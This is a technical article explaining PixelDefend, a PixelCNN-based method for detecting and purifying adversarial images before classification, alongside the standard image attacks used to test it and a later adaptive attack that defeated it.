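# PixelDefend: purifying adversarial images with a PixelCNN density model

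## Adversarial images and the PixelCNN density model

PixelDefend is meant to protect image classifiers, the neural networks that assign labels such as "ship" or "frog" to pictures, from adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *PixelDefend*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. It uses a PixelCNN, a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible image. PixelDefend uses those probabilities to flag suspicious inputs, and it changes each input slightly to make it more probable before classification. In one of the paper's main tests, an ordinary classifier scored 0% on attacked images without the defence and 46% with it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*,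 then attacked the defended system as a whole and reduced its accuracy to 9%.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. The classifier AlexNet, for example, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". A fair number of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

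Stated formally, an adversarial example x′ made from an image x meets two conditions. It is close to x by some measure of distance, and the classifier gives it a label other than the true label of x. The work on PixelDefend measures closeness by the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value:

‖x − x′‖∞ = max(|x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ|)

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this limit as a budget: the attacker may change any number of pixels, each by up to the limit. They also concede that no distance metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

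The attack budget, ε_attack, is the most an attacker may change any colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Many papers rescale colours to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Song and colleagues describe changes of this size, roughly 3% of the full range, as barely perceptible. The attacker still has many possible changes to choose from, because a small colour photograph has thousands of values and each can take any of 17 settings, from 8 below the original to 8 above.

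Song and colleagues used two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. With a budget of 8, an attacker can choose among about 17 to the power 3,072 versions of a single photograph. Fashion MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, also in ten classes, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. Its makers designed it as a harder substitute for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The classifiers were two common types of network, a 62-layer ResNet and a 16-layer VGG.

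### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its architecture and weights. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show how fast and in which direction the classifier's error changes as each colour value changes. The term "white-box" is ambiguous when a defence sits in front of the classifier. Song and colleagues define it as access to the classifier's weights, while Athalye and colleagues define it as access to both the classifier and the defence.

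A defence can be tested with an oblivious or an adaptive attack. In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes an adversarial image against the bare classifier, ignoring the defence, and then submits it to the defended system. An adaptive attack targets the whole system, using a complete description of the defence. Athalye and colleagues call the oblivious attacker unrealistic and hold that anyone who proposes a defence must at least attempt an adaptive attack on it.

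Both kinds of test measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Carlini and Wagner point out that this is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might do more damage. For example, defensive distillation, an earlier defence that retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner wrote new attacks that succeeded against it on every image. A system can therefore have a robust accuracy of 46% under one attack and 9% under another, and the lower number is the relevant one for security.

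### The attacks

Random perturbation is the weakest attack in the PixelDefend experiments and serves as a baseline. It adds a random integer between −ε_attack and ε_attack to each colour value. Classifiers mostly tolerate this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that noise with a mean of zero has, on average, no component along any particular direction, so its many small effects on the classifier tend to cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that digits under heavy random noise were hardly readable but still classified correctly 51% of the time, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

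The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, makes the pushes agree. Let L(x, y) be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, for image x with true label y. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

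x′ = x + ε_attack · sign(∇L(x, y))

This takes a single gradient computation, and it works because small changes to many inputs add up. If a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds the results, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the sum by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and even a small photograph has thousands.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, recompute the gradient after each step and clip the result so that it stays inside the budget:

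xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each colour value to within ε_attack of the original. Song and colleagues use α = 1 and set the number of steps with a rule from Kurakin and colleagues. For ε_attack = 8, the rule gives 10 steps, which is enough to reach the edge of the allowed region.

The same update is also called projected gradient descent (PGD), and researchers often treat BIM and PGD as one attack. Those who distinguish them do so by the starting point. The software library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD without a random start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker who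 uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This conjecture made PGD a standard benchmark, but it assumes that the attacker's gradients are informative.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. For a linear classifier, whose classes meet at flat boundaries, this change moves the image straight to the nearest boundary, and a formula gives it directly. For a neural network, the method approximates the curved boundaries as flat near the current point, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, the resulting perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

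The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) also minimises the change, by a general-purpose optimiser. It searches for a perturbation δ that makes

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

as small as possible, where f is zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The version of f that Carlini and Wagner prefer compares the network's raw score for the wanted label with its highest score for any other. The constant c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one, and the attack looks for the smallest c that still succeeds. Song and colleagues clip the output of both DeepFool and CW to keep it within ε_attack. Since these two attacks stop once the label has changed, their images tend to lie only just across the boundary, whereas FGSM spends the whole budget on every value.

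Adversarial training, the main alternative to PixelDefend discussed below, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the attacker picks the perturbation that maximises the loss, and the weights are trained to minimise this worst-case loss. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

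### How a PixelCNN assigns a probability

All of these attacks work on the classifier. PixelDefend brings in a second network that knows nothing about labels and models only what the training images look like. van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the PixelCNN as a faster relative of the recurrent models in their title. It treats an image as a sequence in raster order, row by row from the top and left to right within each row, and predicts each value from the ones before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

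p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Within each pixel the order is red, green, blue, so the prediction for green can use the red value and the prediction for blue can use both. A convolutional network makes all the predictions, and masks set some of its weights to zero so that no prediction can depend on a value later in the order. For each colour value, the network outputs a 256-way softmax, a list of probabilities that sum to one, one for each possible value from 0 to 255.

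This construction makes the likelihood exact. Many generative models can only estimate or bound the probability of an image, because an exact calculation would have to sum over every setting of their hidden variables. A PixelCNN has no hidden variables. For an image with just two values, summing p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) over all settings of x₂ leaves p(x₁), and summing that over all settings of x₁ gives one. The same holds for 3,072 values, so the product is a proper probability without rescaling. The likelihood is exact only as the model's own probability, and the model may match the real distribution of photographs well or poorly.

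The network can score an existing image quickly because it already has every value and can compute all the predictions in parallel. Generating an image is slow, since the network must produce the values one at a time and feed each one back in before predicting the next, thousands of times. PixelDefend is also slow because it rewrites an image value by value in the same order.

Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, changed how the model expresses its predictions. A softmax treats the 256 values as unrelated categories, so the network has to learn from data that 128 is close to 127. PixelCNN++ instead assumes an underlying continuous intensity, describes it with a mixture of a few bell-shaped logistic distributions, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The probability of a value x between 1 and 254 is then

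P(x) = Σₖ πₖ [ σ((x + 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ) ]

where σ is the logistic function and component k has weight πₖ, centre μₖ and width sₖ. The bracket is the share of component k that falls within half a unit of x. At 0 and 255 the outermost interval extends to infinity, so no probability leaks outside the valid range. About five components are enough, and the network has far fewer numbers to output. Song and colleagues built on the PixelCNN++ code but put the softmax back. The choice has little bearing on the defence, because the mixture also yields a probability for each of the 256 values.

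### Bits per dimension

The probability of any particular photograph is absurdly small, so researchers report it on a logarithmic scale. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the image's probability, divided by the number of colour values:

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / n

A higher score means that the model assigns the image a lower probability. Van den Oord and colleagues interpret the score as the number of bits per colour value that a compression scheme based on the model would need. The score is 8 for a model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to all 256 values. On CIFAR-10 test images, the original PixelCNN scored 3.14, PixelCNN++ scored 2.92, and the model that Song and colleagues trained averaged 3.0. On Fashion MNIST, theirs averaged 2.7.

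Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to enormous ratios of probability. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so at 3.0 bits per dimension its probability is 2 to the power −9,216. At 4.5, a cut-off that Song and colleagues use in one of their arguments, the exponent is −13,824. The first image is therefore 2 to the power 4,608 times as probable as the second, a number with nearly 1,400 digits. Even a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension, far too small to notice on a plot, is a factor of more than a billion. The PixelDefend paper describes adversarial images as "several orders of magnitude" less likely than clean ones, but a pair of images with almost the same bits per dimension could fit that description, so the measured distributions are needed to judge the size of the effect.

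The scale also explains why the model assigns such low probability to images with random noise. Independent noise with 17 equally likely settings takes at least log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits per value to encode. No density model can average below 4.1 bits per value on CIFAR-10 images with that noise, except for values near the ends of the colour range, where clipping removes some settings.

A PixelCNN's score in bits per dimension seems to depend mostly on predicting fine local texture, and comparatively little on getting the object right. Salimans and colleagues limited a PixelCNN's input to a patch 11 pixels wide and 5 high above the current pixel, plus the 5 pixels to its left. It still reached 3.11, slightly better than the original PixelCNN, and with a somewhat larger patch and more capacity it reached 3.03. The images that such a model generated lacked global structure. Adversarial perturbations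 disturb local texture, so a PixelCNN is promising for detecting small changes but less obviously suited to judging what a picture shows.

### The covariate-shift hypothesis

Song and colleagues built PixelDefend on the hypothesis that adversarial images lie mostly in low-probability regions of the training distribution, even though they differ very little from clean images. They attribute classifiers' failures on these images mainly to covariate shift, in which test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs but the correct rule for labelling them stays the same. The paper compares this to a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits that then has to read house numbers in street photographs.

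The idea that adversarial images lie where training data is sparse is appealing partly because it would explain why images made to fool one network can also fool others. Classifiers trained on the same dataset all lack examples in the same regions, so they might well all misclassify images there. If adversarial images exploited quirks of one network, there would be no reason to expect them to fool another.

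Earlier papers had also linked adversarial images to low probability. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of classifiers that do well on natural data but break down at points of low probability. However, they attributed adversarial examples to the near-linear way networks add up many small changes, which also explains why the same examples fool different networks, if those networks learn similar weights. An adversarial image could therefore be improbable without that being what fools the classifier. Random noise is hard to explain under PixelDefend's hypothesis, since it makes images much less probable but does far less harm than adversarial changes.

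A PixelCNN can test whether adversarial images lie in low-probability regions by scoring them. The defence also relies on the claim that low probability causes the classifier to fail, in which case moving an image to a nearby, more probable one should restore the right label. This causal claim is harder to test by scoring images. The defence protects against an attacker who knows about the purifier only if adversarial examples are also scarce, or at least very hard to find, among the purifier's outputs.

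## How PixelDefend changes an image

Song and colleagues describe the intuition behind PixelDefend on their conference poster, where they suggest that making an adversarial image more probable might reduce the harm it does. PixelDefend searches for a more probable image without using the classifier or any labels, so an operator can put it in front of a classifier already in use without retraining that classifier.

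### The optimisation problem

Let X be the image that arrives, which an attacker may or may not have altered. PixelDefend looks for an image X* that solves

maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

The defence radius, ε_defend, is the most that PixelDefend may change any colour value on the 0 to 255 scale. Ideally p would be the true distribution of the training images, but nobody knows it, so Song and colleagues use the probability from a PixelCNN that they trained on the same images as the classifier.

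PixelDefend limits how far the purified image can be from the received image, because the defender never has the clean original. If the attacker's budget is no larger than ε_defend, the original is among the permitted candidates. However, the solution is the most probable image within range, which could be a different one.

An exact search is infeasible. With ε_defend = 16, each colour value has up to 33 permitted settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 33³⁰⁷² candidates. The values also can't be chosen independently, since each one affects the network's predictions for later values. Song and colleagues therefore use a greedy approximation, which fixes one value at a time without revising earlier ones.

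### One pass through the image

Song and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1. It begins with X* as a copy of the input X. It then visits each row, column and colour channel in the PixelCNN's own order. At each position it does the following:

1. Read the received value x from X.
2. Set the allowed window, from max(x − ε_defend, 0) to min(x + ε_defend, 255).
3. Run the PixelCNN on X* to get a probability for each of the 256 possible values at this position.
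4. Write the most probable value in the window into X*.

The window is always centred on the received value, so no value can change by more than ε_defend. But the probabilities depend on the purified values already in X*. Later positions still hold their received values, but the masks hide them.

PixelDefend changes an image in much the same way that a PixelCNN generates a new one. Ordinary generation draws each value at random from all 256 according to their probabilities, while PixelDefend takes the most probable value in a narrow window around the original value. This involves no randomness, so the same input always produces the same output. Song and colleagues compare the method to greedy decoding in sequence-to-sequence models, such as translation systems that choose the most probable next word at each step.

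Suppose ε_defend is 16 and the received value is 120, so the window runs from 104 to 136. If the PixelCNN gives 130 the highest probability, the output is 130. If it gives 180 the highest probability, and the probabilities rise steadily towards 180, the output is 136, the top of the window. But a softmax can have several peaks. If there were also a smaller peak at 110, and it was the highest point in the window, the output would be 110, even though that moves the pixel away from 180. The window is shorter near the ends of the scale, so a received value of 5 gives a window from 0 to 21.

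Purification can remove an attacker's change, but it doesn't always. In the same example, suppose the clean value was 120, the attacker raised it to 128, and the purified values before it are the same in both cases. If 130 is the most probable value, the output is 130 with or without the attack, because 130 falls inside the window for every received value from 114 to 146. If the most probable value is 180 and the probabilities rise towards it, the clean value becomes 136 and the attacked value becomes 144, so the full change of 8 survives. That change may also alter other values, because later predictions depend on this one.

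### Greedy choice and joint probability

Taking the most probable value at every position does not always produce the most probable image. Consider an image with two pixels, each either 0 or 1, and a window wide enough to allow either value. The model gives the first pixel a 0.6 chance of being 0. If the first pixel is 0, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first pixel is 1, the second has a 0.9 chance of being 1.

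The greedy procedure sets the first pixel to 0, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The image then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, whichever value the procedure gives the second pixel. Setting both pixels to 1 would give a higher probability, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but Algorithm 1 cannot find that image because it would have to choose the less probable value for the first pixel.

PixelDefend is meant to make an image more probable, but its steps don't guarantee this and can even make the image less probable. If the input in this example already had both pixels set to 1, PixelDefend would reduce its probability from 0.36 to 0.30.

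Song and colleagues used PixelDefend to purify a small set of real photographs attacked with FGSM. The purified images were more probable than the attacked ones, but still less probable than clean ones. The attack budget was 8. If the defence radius was 16, as in their other CIFAR-10 experiments, every clean original lay within range, and an exact search would have found an image at least as probable as the original. PixelDefend's greedy pass therefore probably stopped well short of the maximum.

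### Searching by gradient instead

The natural alternative is to adjust all the values together by following the gradient of log p(X*). Song and colleagues tried this with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser for problems where every variable has lower and upper limits. It uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which usually allows better steps than plain gradient ascent. The researchers attacked the first 10 images of the CIFAR-10 test set with FGSM at a budget of 8, then ran L-BFGS-B from 100 random starting points for each image.

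Most of these 1,000 runs failed to reduce the bits per dimension of the attacked images. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Song and colleagues write that the method usually produced images even less probable than the adversarial ones. They attribute this to the PixelCNN's "rugged gradient landscape" and later cite the failure as one reason to think gradient attacks on PixelDefend would also work poorly.

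By contrast, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) successfully optimised the likelihood by gradient descent, using a PixelCNN that kept the logistic mixture of PixelCNN++ instead of the softmax.

The output layer matters because a colour value affects the image's probability in two ways. The value has its own probability, given the values before it, and it also helps predict the values after it. In a softmax model, the value's own probability comes from a table with entries for 120 and 121 but nothing in between, so it has no slope. Software can still compute a gradient through the value's effect on later predictions, but that gradient leaves out the most direct information, which is whether moving the value from 120 towards 130 would make it more probable. The logistic mixture is a smooth formula that accepts any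 real number, so its slope includes this information.

Jayaram and Thickstun (2021), in *Parallel and Flexible Sampling from Autoregressive Models via Langevin Dynamics*, make the general point that for a distribution over discrete values the gradient of log p "is not even well-defined". They wanted to generate images and sound by gradient steps, and they repaired the problem by blurring each table entry into a bell curve:

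p_σ(xᵢ | earlier values) = Σₖ p(eₖ | earlier values) · φ_σ(xᵢ − eₖ)

Here eₖ is the k-th permitted value and φ_σ is a Gaussian of width σ. The sum is smooth in xᵢ, so it has a usable gradient. Jayaram and Thickstun also fine-tuned the network to predict from noisy earlier values. They gradually reduced σ during the search so that the blurred distribution approached the original one.

The softmax is therefore a likely reason L-BFGS-B failed, but this is an inference, because Song and colleagues do not explain how they computed the gradient. The random starting points may also have contributed. Noise spread evenly over 33 settings takes at least 5.0 bits per value to encode, far more than a clean image, so a run that began with such noise had to raise the likelihood a long way.

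In *Solving Inverse Computational Imaging Problems using Deep Pixel-level Prior*, Dave, Vadathya and colleagues (2018) used a PixelCNN++ to reconstruct photographs from incomplete camera measurements. They started from uniform noise and alternated gradient steps that raised the likelihood with corrections that made the image fit the measurements. They found that the choice of starting image had little effect on the result. Their task differed from purification because the measurements helped guide the search. Still, together with the result from Uesato and colleagues, their finding suggests that the ruggedness was specific to one version of the model, and it weakens the case that PixelCNN likelihoods are inherently hard to optimise by gradient.

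### Running cost

Unlike Algorithm 1, gradient search can update every value in parallel. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues used the gradient version of PixelDefend in their experiments, so their results are for a method closely related to Algorithm 1.

As written, Algorithm 1 runs the network once for each colour channel of each pixel, or 3,072 times for a CIFAR-10 image. With the softmax variant that Salimans and colleagues tested, an implementation needs only one run per pixel, or 1,024 in total, because a single run produces everything needed for a pixel's three channels. For each pixel, the network outputs 1,536 numbers: 256 scores per channel, plus coefficients that adjust the green and blue scores once the preceding channels are known.

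Even so, a straightforward implementation wastes most of its computation. Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017) report in *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models* that generating 16 images of 32 by 32 pixels with PixelCNN++ took more than 11 minutes on a Tesla K40 graphics card, or about 40 seconds per image. At every step, the program recomputed the network's internal results for the whole surrounding region, although almost all of them were unchanged.

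They solved this by storing those results. Each layer keeps a cache as wide as the image and as tall as the layer's filter. When the program finishes a row, it replaces the oldest row in the cache with the new one. Layers that work at a reduced resolution update their caches less often, and the part of the network that uses only the rows above can process a whole row at once. Caching does not change the output. It also works well for PixelDefend because a purified value never changes again, so the stored results stay valid.

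Ramachandran and colleagues found that caching sped up PixelCNN++ by up to 183 times, with the largest gains when they generated many images together. Caching can help much less than this. *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (2020) describes a sampling method that updates many values in parallel. On CIFAR-10, this method was 2.09 times as fast as PixelCNN++ sampling without caching and 1.20 times as fast as sampling with caching, which implies that caching alone made sampling about 1.7 times as fast.

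With the caching method, PixelDefend processed an average of 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one NVIDIA TITAN Xp graphics card. At that rate, the 10,000 test images take about 46 minutes. This may be fast enough for occasional uploads, but it is slow for classifying video. The number of steps also grows with the number of pixels, and a 224 by 224 image, a common size for classifiers of larger photographs, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Song and colleagues suggest that a future system could avoid the search by training a separate network to purify images directly.

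### Choosing the defence radius

PixelDefend cannot undo the attacker's changes if the radius is too small, but purification may change what the picture shows if the radius is too large. Song and colleagues chose values that overestimated the attack budget but kept accuracy on clean images high. They used 16 for CIFAR-10, where they tested budgets of 2, 8 and 16, and 32 for Fashion MNIST, where they tested 8 and 25. They kept the same radius for every budget on a dataset because a defender would not know how strong an attack to expect.

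At the extreme radius of 255, the window would always cover the whole scale, so the received image would not influence any choice. PixelDefend would turn every input into the same picture, and the classifier would give every input the same label. This picture need not be the mode, the single most probable image, although Song and colleagues describe it that way. As the two-pixel example shows, a greedy pass can miss the mode.

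The radius constraint alone does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its meaning. Song and colleagues argue that purification makes only imperceptible changes, so the true label stays the same, but a radius of 16 is already twice the attack budget that they call barely perceptible. The attacker's changes and the defender's can also add up. After an attack with a budget of 8, a purified CIFAR-10 value can be as far as 24 from the original. On Fashion MNIST, with a budget of 25 and a radius of 32, the distance can reach 57, more than a fifth of the scale. These are worst cases, and purification often moves a value back towards the original.

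PixelDefend also changes clean images. An average uncertainty of 3.0 bits per value is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely values, so the actual value in a clean photograph is often not the most probable one. PixelDefend replaces it anyway, which probably removes some of the natural variation in texture. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend lowered an ordinary ResNet's accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 85%.

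Dave and colleagues saw a similar effect in their reconstructions. When they updated every pixel at every gradient step, the results looked washed out, which they attributed to the model's tendency to give neighbouring pixels the same value. Leaving out a random 25% of the pixels at each step restored some texture and raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of fidelity, from 26.3 to 27.9 decibels in one test. They did not limit changes to a fixed window as PixelDefend does, so the problem is probably milder in PixelDefend, though it should get worse as the window's radius grows.

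### Adaptive PixelDefend

Song and colleagues also propose a version that sets the radius according to the probability of the input. The idea is to leave probable images almost alone and allow large changes only to improbable ones. Their implementation is a simple switch based on bits per dimension:

ε_defend = 0 if BPD(X) is below the threshold; otherwise ε_defend keeps its fixed value

With a radius of zero, the image goes to the classifier unchanged. Scoring an image takes only one parallel run of the PixelCNN, so the switch also saves time by skipping the slow pass for any image below the threshold.

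The published description reverses this rule. It states that the radius becomes zero when the input's "probability is below a threshold value", which would leave suspicious images untouched and purify the ones that look clean. The sentence before it describes the opposite intention, and the workshop version contains the same contradiction. The mistake probably comes from confusing probability with bits per dimension, the unit used for the thresholds, in which a low score means a high probability.

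The adaptive version's thresholds were 3.2 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 1.8 for Fashion MNIST, while clean test images averaged 3.0 and 2.7. A CIFAR-10 image with an average score therefore falls below the threshold and passes through unchanged. On Fashion MNIST, the average is well above the threshold, so all but unusually probable images go through the full purification.

Song and colleagues used validation data to set each threshold to the "lowest value" that did not weaken the defence against the strongest attack. This also makes sense only on the probability scale, because in bits per dimension the lowest safe threshold would be zero, which purifies everything. They concede that choosing a threshold this way makes the adaptive version "not strictly attack-agnostic", because it relies on knowing which attacks to expect. The ordinary version also depends on the expected attack,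 though less strongly, because its radius has to exceed the attacker's budget, which the defender can only guess.

The researchers tested the adaptive version only with a ResNet that they had also trained on FGSM examples. This combination classified 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 86% to 88% for the same network with ordinary PixelDefend. However, an attacker can bypass the purifier with an adversarial CIFAR-10 image that scores below 3.2 bits per dimension, because the adaptive version passes such images to the classifier unchanged.

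## Likelihood measurements and the p-value test

The PixelCNN that guides purification can also help detect adversarial images, because an input is suspicious if the model assigns it a much lower likelihood than ordinary photographs. Song and colleagues measured this effect before designing the purifier, and they present the measurements as evidence for the covariate-shift hypothesis.

### Scoring attacked images

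The researchers trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked test images with a budget of 8, targeting a ResNet with 92% test accuracy. They scored the resulting images with the PixelCNN, which had no information about the attacks or the ResNet.

Histograms of the scores showed that even changes this small systematically lowered the likelihood. Random noise, FGSM and BIM shifted the distribution most. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which minimise the change to the image, had a smaller but still clear effect.

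The size of the drop in likelihood was a poor guide to how much an attack reduced accuracy. Random noise was among the easiest changes to detect, yet the ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly. Its accuracy was 15% under FGSM, 6% under DeepFool and 0% under both BIM and CW. One of the two attacks that reduced accuracy to 0% was also one of the two hardest to detect.

Small perturbations are hard to detect partly because clean photographs vary so much. The average clean test image scored 3.0 bits per dimension, but 175 of the 10,000 scored above 4.5. The detector doesn't have an input's clean original, so it can only compare the input with other photographs. Suppose an attack raises the score of a smooth, simple photograph from 2.0 to 2.6. The attacked image is far less probable than its original but still more probable than the average clean image, so it passes.

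Song and colleagues also plotted ROC curves, which show the share of attacked images that the detector flags against the share of normal images that it flags by mistake, at each possible cut-off. A detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal, and a good one rises steeply at the left. As in the histograms, noise, FGSM and BIM were easier to detect than DeepFool and CW.

The normal images in these curves were the PixelCNN's training images. In use, a detector would receive new photographs, which a model usually assigns slightly lower likelihoods than its training images. The curves may therefore understate false alarms somewhat. To check for this, the researchers plotted clean test images as if they were attacks. That curve should follow the diagonal if the model assigns similar likelihoods to new photographs and training images.

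### Scores after purification

Purification made the attacked images much harder to detect. Song and colleagues report that purified DeepFool and CW images were barely distinguishable from clean ones, and that results for the other attacks also moved closer to those for clean images.

A better p-value after purification is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the purifier and the detector use the same PixelCNN. It shows that the greedy search raised the image's likelihood under that model, but not that the image resembles a real photograph in other respects or gets the right label. An operator who wants to use both methods should run the detector first, since purification removes much of the signal that detection relies on.

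### Turning a likelihood into a p-value

A likelihood means little without a reference, so Song and colleagues rank each input against the training images. Let X′ be the input, drawn from some unknown distribution q, and let X₁, …, X_N be the training images, drawn independently from p. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the same distribution as the training images:

H₀: q = p

The alternative is that the two distributions differ. The test statistic T is the number of training images that the PixelCNN rates as no more probable than the input:

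T = number of i for which p_CNN(Xᵢ) ≤ p_CNN(X′)

A small T means that almost every training image is more probable than the input. The test uses exchangeability to judge how surprising a given T is. Images are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability, as with independent draws from one distribution. If the null hypothesis is true, the input is one of N + 1 exchangeable images and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

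The paper expresses this by swapping images. For each training image Xᵢ, let Tᵢ be the value that the statistic would take if Xᵢ were the input and X′ took its place in the reference set. Under the null hypothesis, every Tᵢ has the same distribution as T. The p-value is the share of the N + 1 possible arrangements, including the actual one, in which the statistic is at most T:

p = (1 + number of i for which Tᵢ ≤ T) / (N + 1)

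Swapping two images leaves the ranking itself unchanged, so Tᵢ ≤ T exactly when Xᵢ is no more probable than X′. There are T such images, which gives

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If 499 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are no more probable than the input, then T = 499 and p = 500/50,001, or about 0.01. A clean image would rank this low or lower about 1% of the time. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less should therefore produce about 100 false alarms per 10,000 clean images.

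The smallest possible p-value is 1/50,001, or about 0.00002, which occurs when the input is less probable than every training image. An image only slightly less probable than the least probable training image therefore gets the same p-value as pure static.

The p-value separates attacked images from clean ones no better than the raw likelihood does, because it never falls as the likelihood rises, so both put inputs in the same order, apart from ties. In the earlier workshop version, Song and colleagues drew their ROC curves from the raw likelihood. The p-value adds a cut-off with a known false-alarm rate, which an operator can set without any examples of attacks.

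### How exact the p-value is

Song and colleagues call these p-values "exact". The derivation would justify this if the PixelCNN treated all N + 1 images alike, but they trained it on N of them. Swapping the input with a training image would have produced a slightly different model, and the formula doesn't account for this. In the extreme case, if a model had memorised its training set and gave low probability to everything else, every new photograph, however ordinary, would rank last and get a p-value of 1/50,001.

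Real PixelCNNs show a mild form of this. Salimans and colleagues warn that the model is "powerful enough to overfit on training data", so they use dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. In *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016), the original PixelCNN scored 3.08 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 training images and 3.14 on test images. An improved version scored 2.90 and 3.03.

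Such a gap appears to cause only a modest error at ordinary cut-offs. If the scores of clean images follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.0, and 1.75% of them exceed 4.5, their standard deviation is about 0.7. A gap of 0.13, the larger of the two above, would then raise a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% to about 1.6%. This estimate is rough because the bell curve is an assumption and the gap comes from a different model.

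A check by Song and colleagues supports this. If the p-values are accurate, those of clean test images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the researchers found them "almost uniform". The check provides little evidence about the very smallest p-values, however, because among 10,000 clean test images, only about 100 should have p-values of 0.01 or less, and most likely none would have the minimum of 1/50,001.

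A better design ranks the input against clean images held out from training. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses this approach, which uses the same formula with n held-out calibration images in place of the training set. For a clean input, the chance of a p-value of t or less is then at most t, for any t between 0 and 1. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) also sets its detector's threshold with held-out images, to allow for overfitting. Training the scoring model on separate data remains common practice, according to *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026).

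Images held out for calibration cannot also train the model. A smaller reference set also raises the smallest possible p-value, which is about 0.0001 with 10,000 images. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set will get more false alarms than expected. With 10,000 calibration images and a cut-off of 0.01, the actual rate would usually lie between 0.8% and 1.2%.

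The guarantee holds for any scoring model. Even a model that scored images at random would give clean inputs uniformly distributed p-values, though it would be useless for detecting attacks. Near-uniform p-values on clean test images therefore show that the false-alarm rate is about right, but they are not evidence that the PixelCNN has learned the true distribution of photographs, which the covariate-shift argument also depends on.

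### What a small p-value means

Rejecting the null hypothesis means only that an image is unusual. A grainy photograph from a cheap camera could get a small p-value without any attack. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this point in *USAD* about a related family of detectors. Those detectors test "distributional equality rather than adversariality", so they may also flag harmless changes in the data.

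The p-value is not the probability that an image is clean. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector flags every input with a p-value below 0.01, including all the adversarial ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 100 adversarial images and about 1,000 clean ones, so roughly nine in ten flagged images are clean.

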